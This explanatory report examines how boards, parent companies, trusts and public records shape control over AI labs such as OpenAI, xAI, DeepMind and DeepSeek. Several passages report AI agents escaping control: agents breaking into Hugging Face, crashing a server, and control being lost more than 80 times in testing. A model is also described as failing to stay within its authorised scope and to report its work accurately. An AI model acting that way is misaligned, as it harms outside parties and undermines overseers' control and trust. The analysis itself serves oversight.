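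Press reports at the time put SpaceX's value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. If xAI had really been worth only $125 billion, they would have received a fifth of a company worth $1.125 trillion, or $225 billion. The extra $100 billion would have come from SpaceX's existing shareholders. Investors with similar stakes in both companies would have gained or lost little, but someone who owned only SpaceX shares would have lost about a tenth of their value.

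In a merger between two listed companies that the same person controls, the boards would normally appoint special committees of independent directors, which would hire their own advisers and obtain opinions on whether the price was fair. Shareholders would vote after reading an account of the negotiations. The D&O Diary makes this comparison and points out that Musk could settle the relative values and close the deal while both companies were private, before informing investors. The companies carried out the merger through two new Nevada entities, set up on 21 January. If the important approvals went through these entities, Nevada's more lenient rules for controlling shareholders might apply.

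Outsiders have no committee report to check the valuation against, and they cannot tell whether SpaceX's directors examined the safety of xAI's models before acquiring them. None of this proves that the price was unfair. Private companies may negotiate carefully without publishing anything, and their investors are usually wealthy or professional.

The directors had reasons to ask. About half of xAI's twelve co-founders had left when The D&O Diary was writing. In June Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court, alleging that xAI had dismissed him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. According to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims*, Kim says he lost his job days before he was to present findings on the model's safety and bias. He also alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, misrepresented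 data about a Grok coding model to avoid tests that European rules required.

These are one side's allegations, but they are unusual because Kim does not blame Musk. He says Musk had told managers to test the models properly and follow the rules. If that is true, Musk did not get the tests he had ordered, even though he owned xAI and had nearly complete power over it. A board committee that heard directly from engineers might have discovered the missing tests sooner than Musk did. SpaceX is a defendant even though it keeps xAI in a separate subsidiary and did not own it when Kim lost his job.

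Shareholders now have little chance of testing such matters in court. SpaceX's governing documents send shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court or to private arbitration, and prohibit class actions. Lawyers expect challenges to these untested terms, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Texas also lets companies set a minimum shareholding for such claims, which may be a further obstacle. Charles Elson, who founded a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, says in DT Next's *Musk likely to merge SpaceX and Tesla into $4 trillion tech conglomerate* that Musk "can do almost anything he wishes".

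The possible merger with Tesla is following a more formal process, since both companies now have public shareholders. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that SpaceX confirmed its special committee in a filing. Musk has acknowledged that he cannot take part in the committees' discussions. But he also publicly endorsed the merger, which worried some of the people involved, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's Public Endorsement Of SpaceX-Tesla Merger Worries Insiders*. They were thinking of Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar panel company in which Musk had a large stake. Tesla did not use an independent committee for that deal, and shareholders sued. Tesla's other directors settled for $60 million, and the courts later found the deal fair.

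An independent special committee can protect Tesla's shareholders from overpaying or selling too cheaply in a merger. But its job is to judge the transaction, so it will have no reason to examine how Grok behaves unless a safety problem affects the price. Assessors should therefore not count such a committee as evidence of safety oversight.

### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders who cannot elect directors can still make requests of the board. American rules let fairly small investors put a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting, although the result is usually only advisory. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, proposed that Amazon create a board committee on AI, and shareholders voted it down. That December, about 36% of votes at Microsoft's meeting supported a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, for a report on how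 the company obtains data to train its AI. The group made similar proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2025, and none passed.

Alphabet's shareholders had three proposals about AI on their ballot in June 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc*. They covered the board's oversight of AI, AI-generated misinformation, and the use of data in AI. A separate proposal would have given every share one vote. Another, whose text ICCR (2026) published, asked the board to report on weaknesses in its controls over user data that could help governments carry out surveillance or censorship. The board recommended voting against every shareholder proposal. Page and Brin together had enough votes to defeat any of them, so the overall result is weak evidence of what other investors wanted.

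An assessor can estimate outside support from the counts that companies must file after a meeting. If the insiders vote against a proposal, its support among everyone else is its total support divided by the fraction of votes that the insiders do not hold. Suppose a proposal receives 10% of the total:

| Company | Votes held by insiders | Support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Very few | About 10% |
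| Alphabet | About 51% | About 20% |
| Meta | About 60% | 25% |
| SpaceX | About 82.4% | About 57% |

At SpaceX, most outside shareholders could therefore have supported a proposal even if nine in ten votes went against it. These estimates are probably too low. Founders nearly always vote and some small shareholders do not, so insiders hold a larger share of the votes cast than of all votes.

Outside support is also an imperfect measure of concern about AI. Some investors reject a proposal because they dislike its wording or its sponsor, and large index funds often side with management. SpaceX's shareholders may get to vote on few AI proposals, because Texas's Senate Bill 1057 lets a listed company adopt a rule that shareholders must hold at least 3% of its voting shares, or $1 million worth of them, to submit a proposal.

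### The White House Accord

In September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The agreement has four layers, which resemble the three lines model with a board committee on top. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. An independent board committee receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes any problems they find. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*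 (2026) reproduces the agreement's wording.

If companies follow the agreement, directors will no longer have to rely on the chief executive for all their information about models. The committee's duty to see that the company fixes problems also goes further than Alphabet's risk committee charter, which mainly covers reviewing and reporting. But the agreement does not specify whether a committee may stop a release while the company fixes a problem.

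The US AI accord is not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no penalties and assigns no government agency to check compliance, and that nobody has yet named the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no single testing method, so two auditors could approve very different levels of safety. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also look for a lenient one.

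In corporate groups, it is also unclear which company's board should have the committee. Google signed, but it is a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet, so a committee of Google's own directors would mean little unless Alphabet's board took part. OpenAI has two boards with overlapping members. xAI may not have a board. SpaceX, rather than xAI, attended a meeting with officials on 3 December, which suggests that the government is dealing with xAI through its parent company.

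At that meeting, the signatories agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that January date. By early December they had a timetable, which they had lacked in September, but it was too early to judge their compliance.

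Alphabet and SpaceX could probably meet the committee requirement without appointing new directors. Alphabet could use its risk committee, and SpaceX could use its audit committee. An assessor should then look for a change to the committee's charter, additional meetings, and a record of the auditor speaking to the directors without managers present.

### Whether better boards prevent failures

Studies of banks give little support to the idea that independent directors prevent disasters by themselves. *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) compared 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis. The paper attributes this to these boards raising more new capital, which protected lenders at the expense of existing shareholders. That may have been the right decision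 for the public. Share prices are therefore a poor measure of safety, and a board that delays a profitable but dangerous AI model might look bad on the same test.

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. These directors may have understood the risks and accepted them because taking them was good for shareholders. An AI researcher on a parent company's board could likewise be enthusiastic about building more powerful models, so an assessor should not treat technical knowledge as a sign of caution.

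These studies find associations, and banks with different boards may also have differed in other ways. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) gets closer to cause and effect by comparing companies that new American rules forced to add outside directors with companies that already had enough. After the change, performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where information was hard to obtain. AI labs look more like the second group, because their important facts are technical, secret and quickly out of date. However, the study measured companies' general performance, not accidents.

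The evidence is more favorable for risk managers who have authority and access to the board. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banks on factors including the chief risk officer's seniority and pay, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks did better if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive. Careful banks may have been more likely to appoint strong risk officers, so the appointments may not have caused the better results. Even so, an assessor should probably give more credit for a safety head who reports to the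 board than for one more independent director.

Having a risk committee was not enough. Kirkpatrick's review for the OECD, *The Corporate Governance Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (2009), notes that the risk committee at Lehman Brothers met only twice a year in 2006 and 2007, before the investment bank's collapse deepened the crisis. Bear Stearns, another investment bank, set up a full risk committee shortly before it failed.

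At the time of the first 737 MAX crash, in 2018, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg was the only company employee on Boeing's board, but he also chaired it. The board created an aircraft safety committee in August 2019 and separated the posts of chair and chief executive that October.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. Workers had sent out the aircraft without the bolts that held the panel in place, even though Boeing had by then made the two boardroom changes its critics had most obviously wanted. A month after the blowout, experts convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other staff had very different views of the company's safety culture. We cannot tell from one company's history how many accidents the new committee prevented, and changes on a factory floor can take years.

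## When the parent is a nonprofit: OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT. Unlike Alphabet and SpaceX, the Foundation is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders. Its directors choose their own successors, and its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If the directors neglect that purpose, no owner can vote them out, but the attorneys general of Delaware, where the Foundation is registered, and California, where it operates, can take them to court.

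### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed it to. OpenAI announced the final structure on 28 October 2025.

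The Foundation received a 26% stake in OpenAI Group, and that stake was then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation owns only 26% of the Group, but it alone appoints all the directors because it holds a separate class of shares, Class N. Investors can't outvote it, however many ordinary shares they buy. The Foundation can also remove directors at any time, but Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that this right is not exclusive. Someone else may therefore be able to dismiss a cautious director, although only the Foundation could appoint a replacement.

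The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, requires the Group to get the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission or governance guidelines, sells the company or its material assets, or creates new shares that carry votes on directors. A committee of the Foundation's board has power over model releases, which are not among these reserved matters.

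On safety and security issues, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must normally weigh the mission against profit. This rule matters because outsiders own about three quarters of the Group.

The rule limits directors' reasons, however, and a director can find reasons in the mission to release a model quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, have written that the future will be safer if power over AI is widely distributed (reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A director who wanted an early launch for the money could cite that argument when voting for it, and the real motive would be very hard to prove.

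California's attorney general can enforce OpenAI's commitments, whereas DeepMind's agreement with Google had no known enforcer outside the group. The memorandum ends only if both OpenAI and the attorney general agree in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the Group, or any material reduction in its Class N rights. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review such a change. The notice period gives him time to ask a judge to block the change, though the memorandum does not let him veto it himself.

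### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 as a purely advisory body, with Altman as one of its four leaders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. That September the board gave the committee authority of its own, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair.

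Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the Group's. He may attend every meeting of the Group's board and committees, and he receives all the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. This access would have prevented at least one earlier failure, provided that managers told the Group's directors what was happening. If managers keep a problem from the Group's board, Kolter has no guaranteed way of hearing about it.

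The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the Group also gives the committee what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to give this contract to the attorney general but has not published it. OpenAI also has not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security issue, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

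These powers are clearer for releases than for training and internal use. The committee oversees OpenAI's safety practices in both development and deployment, and an order to reduce a risk could perhaps include stopping a training run. But the memorandum mentions only halting a release. The published wording therefore leaves it unclear whether the committee can halt training or internal use, the activities during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

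Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the first decision on a release, with advice from a group of staff on the model's dangers and safeguards. The committee can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not revised the framework since the restructuring, so the framework mentioned neither the two companies nor the committee's power to halt a release.

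### Nine people on both boards

OpenAI's page on its structure lists eight Foundation directors, and all except Kolter also sit on the Group's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Both attorneys general had required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director, in addition to Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research (on making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He is a non-voting observer on the Group's board.

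If no one has left, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the Group's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. A motion to replace the Group's board would need six votes, so Kolter and Christiano, the two directors who are not on it, would have to persuade four colleagues to vote against themselves or their fellow Group directors.

OpenAI says it gave the Foundation and Group boards nearly the same members to avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap helps because most of the Foundation's directors learn about the Group as members of its board rather than through a chain of executives. They can also act without first explaining a problem to a second board.

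Directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to catch, as directors of the parent, a mistake they missed as directors of the subsidiary. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* calls the two boards virtually identical and says the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Directors on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each, but one of the trainers is the Group's chief compliance officer, so an employee of the subsidiary helps teach them their duties to the parent.

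Any real check on the Group therefore has to come from the committee, especially from the two members who don't sit on the Group's board. The committee's other members in September 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone. If all three are still members, directors who sit on both boards outnumber the others three to two. Altman has no vote on the committee, which is an improvement on the May 2024 arrangement. An assessor should find out whether Kolter can order a temporary halt by himself.

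### The dismissal of November 2023

The nonprofit had six directors in November 2023. Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI, while D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been candid with them but gave the public almost no details.

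Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares that would have valued the company at about $86 billion. After Altman's return, only one of the four directors who had voted to remove him, D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

OpenAI's directors had the votes and the legal power, and they were willing to use them. They failed because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them. A nonprofit board with legal control of a lab still depends on employees who can quit, and OpenAI's board had given its staff little reason to support it.

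The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety. The two may overlap, because Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India was reportedly one cause of the distrust. Still, dismissing a founder is about the most provocative thing a board can do. Employees would lose much less if the committee delayed a launch by a month, so they would have less reason to revolt.

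### Who made the decisions of 2026

The best evidence so far that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back. This meets part of the test Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, since there is a named person and a stop that someone has used. However, Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee intervened.

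The committee's part in the events before the Hugging Face attack is unknown. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed such tests on 7 July, a few days before the attack. A well-informed committee could have objected on any of these dates. After the attack, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident with the committee's oversight.

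OpenAI then slowed or stopped work on several models, including GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking abilities had raised concern inside the company. The table lists the main decisions of 2026 and the committee's known role in each.

| Decision | Who announced or explained it | Committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Delays of two models, by May | Kolter, in court | Formally requested both |
| Slowing of work on Astra, 7 August | OpenAI | None known |
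| Two-week pause in some training, disclosed in August | OpenAI | None known |
| Restart of a large training run, 28 August | OpenAI | None known |
| Pause in training the latest models, late September | OpenAI | None known |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | None known |

OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed which body took any of the last five decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House it planned to delay Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the August training pause only to the company. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain, a manager, says that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work to users. The article does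 not mention the board or the committee.

The committee may have approved these decisions or demanded some of them. Managers may equally have made them alone and told the committee afterwards. The committee's apparent absence from the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra does not prove that oversight is weak, because an overseer has nothing to correct if managers stop a dangerous model themselves. But an assessor should credit the decision to management until OpenAI shows otherwise.

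Decisions to go ahead are a harder test of the committee's independence. OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the "critical" level of danger, but it had not published the update when it announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. In the meantime it restarted the large training run, which OpenAI says it did after setting new safety and security requirements. The committee had good reason to examine both the requirements and the restart, and a record of that discussion would be better evidence of its independence than another cancelled launch.

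Urgent stops are a job for staff. OpenAI has introduced a system that alerts its safety, security and research teams to serious violations during training. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The committee could usefully check how often they pause, and whether anyone is penalized for a false alarm.

In November 2026, Bonta, who had negotiated the 2025 conditions, sued both the Foundation and the Group under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered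 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations, but by suing the Foundation too, Bonta has put the parent at legal risk for what happened in its subsidiary.

### Anthropic's trust

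Anthropic has no parent, but an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, helps choose its board. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, starting with one of five and rising in stages to a majority. It also receives notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company.

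Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the Foundation's directors, since they neither run the company nor gain if its value rises, but they have less power. They can choose directors who take safety seriously, but under the arrangement Anthropic described, they had no right to halt a model and no committee to review releases. If the directors they chose were timid, the trustees could do little before replacing them.

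Anthropic expected the trustees to make most changes to the trust by agreement with either the company's board or its shareholders. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains the right to elect more directors. Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust did not give the percentages.

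At OpenAI, shareholders have no such route. Only the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, and California must get advance notice of changes that would weaken them. But nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. This makes the arrangement vulnerable to directors who come to see the Group's interests as the Foundation's, whereas Anthropic's trust is vulnerable to impatient investors.

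### Does a nonprofit parent protect the mission?

The argument for a nonprofit parent assumes that the parent has a purpose other than profit, that it has the power to stop its subsidiary, that its directors are independent enough to judge the subsidiary fairly, and that they are willing to act. If all four assumptions hold, the lab should be less likely to trade safety for money than one whose parent answers to investors.

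The Foundation has a clear legal purpose, but its wealth complicates that purpose. By September 2026 its stake in the Group was worth close to $200 billion. If delaying a model cut the Group's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper, ten times the $1 billion it had announced as its minimum spending for a year. Directors are not allowed to weigh investors' profits in a safety decision, but they could argue that money for curing diseases is part of the mission. The Foundation's resources do grow with the company, which OpenAI presents as an advantage, but they would also shrink if a delay lowered the company's value.

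Taylor described the Foundation in court as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the board's duties. Even so, Not For Private Gain is right to find his answer worrying, because he chairs both boards and the attorneys general had insisted that the Foundation oversee safety too.

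The best-supported premise is that the Foundation has power over the Group. It appoints every Group director, and its committee can stop a release. The main doubts concern training, the unpublished contract and OpenAI's reported plan to sell shares to the public. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive the sale. The Foundation would have to consent to any loss of the Class N rights, but investors could make their money conditional on that consent.

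The premise about independence is the weakest. Several directors sit on both boards and also have business ties to OpenAI. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are OpenAI customers. The Group must have a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides who counts as independent. The critics also found no evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the Group. This would be fairly easy to fix, because the Group must supply reasonable staff and resources free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs.

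OpenAI can reply that Christiano's appointment improves matters. He knows the technical subject, he has no vote on the Group's board, and the Foundation describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. In November 2026 OpenAI also began letting four outside research organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The organisations would help the committee most if they could report to it without going through managers.

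The two delays that Kolter described suggest that the Foundation is willing to intervene, and the 2023 directors showed that a nonprofit board will sometimes take an enormous risk. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the current directors would block a model that the Group badly wanted to release.

Some critics would reject the argument even if its premises were true. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding the model but argues that a private company should not be making that decision. A nonprofit parent is also a private body, and its directors answer to the public only through two state officials.

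Before OpenAI's structure was final, its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. OpenAI now claims to have the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The claim is defensible as a description of its formal rules. Neither Alphabet nor SpaceX is known to have a board committee with a stated right to halt a release, and Anthropic's trust had no such right when the company announced it. But OpenAI's committee is publicly known to have formally used its rules only twice.

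## What outsiders can learn about control inside a group

The public knows about those two delays mainly because Zico Kolter described them in court. Outsiders rarely learn who made a particular decision about a model. They can find out who owns a lab much more easily, because company law requires most groups to publish it. Information about who has the authority to decide, for example to hold back a release, is only partly public. Boards publish committee charters and labs publish safety frameworks, but these often omit who has the final say.

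### Where to look

The table shows what the main sources usually yield.

| Source | Who owns the lab | Who may decide | Who did decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| American annual report | The main subsidiaries | Very little | Acquisitions and other large transactions |
| Proxy statement | Directors' holdings, and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares | The board and its committees | How often each committee met |
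| Committee charter | Nothing | The committee's remit and powers | Nothing |
| British accounts and company register | Parent companies, and anyone with more than 25% | Who can appoint the directors | Changes of director, with dates |
| Hong Kong and mainland Chinese records | Registered shareholders, and large holders of listed companies | Directors | Very little |
| Safety framework | Nothing | Sometimes the body or job title that approves a release | Nothing |
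| Court records | Sometimes the whole chain | Internal rules on approval | Emails, minutes and testimony |

American listed companies attach a list of subsidiaries to their annual report, but they may omit those that would not be significant even when combined. The threshold for significance is roughly a tenth of the group's assets or income. Alphabet is so large that a big research company can fall below it, and in recent years its list has named only a few subsidiaries and omitted DeepMind Technologies Limited. Proxy statements give more information about ownership, but a company need not disclose whether its risk committee spent a meeting on Gemini or on privacy fines.

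A safety framework is often the only public document about who may release a model. Meta's framework of February 2025 left the decision to a leadership team without naming its members. Google DeepMind's framework names three councils but does not identify which body decides.

Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, so its filings are nearly as informative as an American company's. They disclose, for instance, that a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate a majority of the directors. Alibaba's AI team, Qwen, files nothing because it is not a company. Private companies in Hong Kong must name their directors and shareholders in a public register, but only law enforcement can inspect the separate register of the people who ultimately control them.

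### From DeepMind's British company to Alphabet's voters

Britain has one of the more open company registers, so DeepMind Technologies Limited is a good test of how much an outsider can learn from public records. As of April 2024, Companies House's *DeepMind Technologies Limited* lists DeepMind Holdings Limited as the company's only "person with significant control", with at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors since November 2019. CompTrack's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, which republishes register data, gives DeepMind Holdings' shareholding as 100%.

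DeepMind Holdings is another British company, but its owner is harder to document. DeepMind's *Directors' report* for 2015 named Google Ireland Holdings as the sole owner and Alphabet as the ultimate parent, yet in 2017 Companies House listed Alphabet as the person with significant control. Both can be right, because British rules let a company skip foreign holding companies and name the first parent that already publishes information about its own owners. The register can therefore omit intermediate companies. British companies also name their ultimate parent in the notes to their accounts, which take up about a dozen pages of DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

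From Alphabet upwards, the proxy statement takes over. It shows that Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes.

| Step | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Technologies Limited to DeepMind Holdings Limited | British register | Whether either company's directors discuss models at all |
| DeepMind Holdings Limited to Alphabet | Company accounts and earlier register entries | Which companies now stand in between |
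| Alphabet to Page and Brin | Proxy statement | Whether the two have any private understanding about voting |
| Page and Brin to a decision about a Gemini model | None | Who approved it, who objected and whether any director heard |

These entries omit the last step in the chain of control and the people who run the lab. The head of the lab reports to the chief executive of Google LLC, an American company that none of the entries names.

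The register's information about directors can also mislead. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) show that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman and Jaan Tallinn all resigned as directors on 24 January 2014, and that three new directors joined that day. The notices reached Companies House by 3 February. Hassabis went on running the lab for another twelve years, though a reader of the register might have concluded that he had lost control of it.

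His resignation did matter legally, though. The three new directors, whom Google probably chose, could have agreed on DeepMind's behalf to end the reported ethics agreement, unless it also required the founders' consent. CompTrack lists one of the three, Kenneth Yi, as the only active director, but its list of former directors is clearly incomplete.

Outsiders could also see DeepMind Holdings appear on the companies register in November 2019, less than two weeks after DeepMind Technologies issued £525 million of new shares. At the time, the founders were negotiating with Google over the lab's autonomy. The register doesn't record why the holding company was created, so it might have been a step towards a different structure or a routine tax and accounting matter.

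Old filings can still show useful connections between people. The investor Luke Nosek left DeepMind's board with the founders in 2014 and now sits on the board of SpaceX, which owns a competing lab. But a private British company has nine months after its financial year ends to file its accounts, so DeepMind's accounts for 2026, the year Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, are not due until the end of September 2027.

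### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek has no listed parent, so there is no proxy statement describing who controls it. Reporters used the mainland Chinese company register to work out that Liang Wenfeng held about 84% of DeepSeek in 2024 through two holding entities. The register lists shareholders and directors, but private companies can keep their revenue and profit private. Since November 2024, Chinese companies have also had to tell the government who ultimately owns them, but the public cannot see those filings.

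Even the 84% figure needs care, because the general partner in a Chinese limited partnership normally runs the business, however much money the other partners have put in. An assessor therefore needs to know who each holding entity's general partner is, as well as how the shares are divided.

High-Flyer may have power over DeepSeek without owning it, because the fund built large computing clusters before the lab existed. If DeepSeek depends on chips that High-Flyer still owns, the fund's managers could interrupt a training run. The terms for using the chips would be in a private contract. Because Liang controls both businesses, this power would matter most if he left one of them or if High-Flyer's other partners disagreed with him.

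DeepSeek's technical papers describe how it trained its models and list the contributors, but those lists do not show who approved a release. Liang presumably could have stopped any release, but an assessor should record that as an inference. The assessor should record who actually decided as unknown, rather than assume that nobody checked.

### xAI's benefit status

Public state records showed that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation, but for a long time hardly anyone looked at them. Musk set up the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. xAI had given up that status by 9 May 2024, but the change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from the records. In the meantime, Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public mission, and his lawyers reportedly still described xAI as a benefit corporation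 in a court filing.

xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation, whose directors must consider how their decisions affect employees, customers, the community and the environment. Members of the public cannot enforce this duty, and Musk controlled xAI anyway, so the change probably made little difference to who could stop a release of Grok. But it also ended xAI's duty to publish a yearly report on the good it had done, which might have given outsiders something to check.

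The record shows that the status ended but not who proposed ending it or why. Nevada generally requires two-thirds of the votes for such a change, so the largest shareholders must have known. They had no duty to tell anyone else, and a company that has advertised a public purpose has little reason to announce dropping it. Assessors should check a lab's legal form against the state register every time they update an assessment. The search is cheap, and it could have uncovered this change more than a year earlier.

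### California: the group's revenue, the lab's duty

New AI laws require companies to publish more, but they apply to the developer of a model. If the developer is a subsidiary, its parent may have no duties under them.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Meta's lab is a division, so Meta itself is the developer of the lab's models. Grok's developer is probably the xAI subsidiary, unless SpaceX started the training run.

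The heaviest duties fall on a large frontier developer, meaning one that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues in excess of" $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through intermediaries. A lab that earns $20 million therefore counts as large if its parent's other businesses earn $600 million. The lab, but not its parent, must then publish a safety framework and meet the other duties of a large developer.

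The words "under common control" also cover sister companies. If Liang controls both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the fund's revenue counts towards DeepSeek's total even if the fund owns none of the lab. DeepSeek may still fall outside the law because it trains its models efficiently. Its V3 model used about 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the law's threshold. Later models may have come closer.

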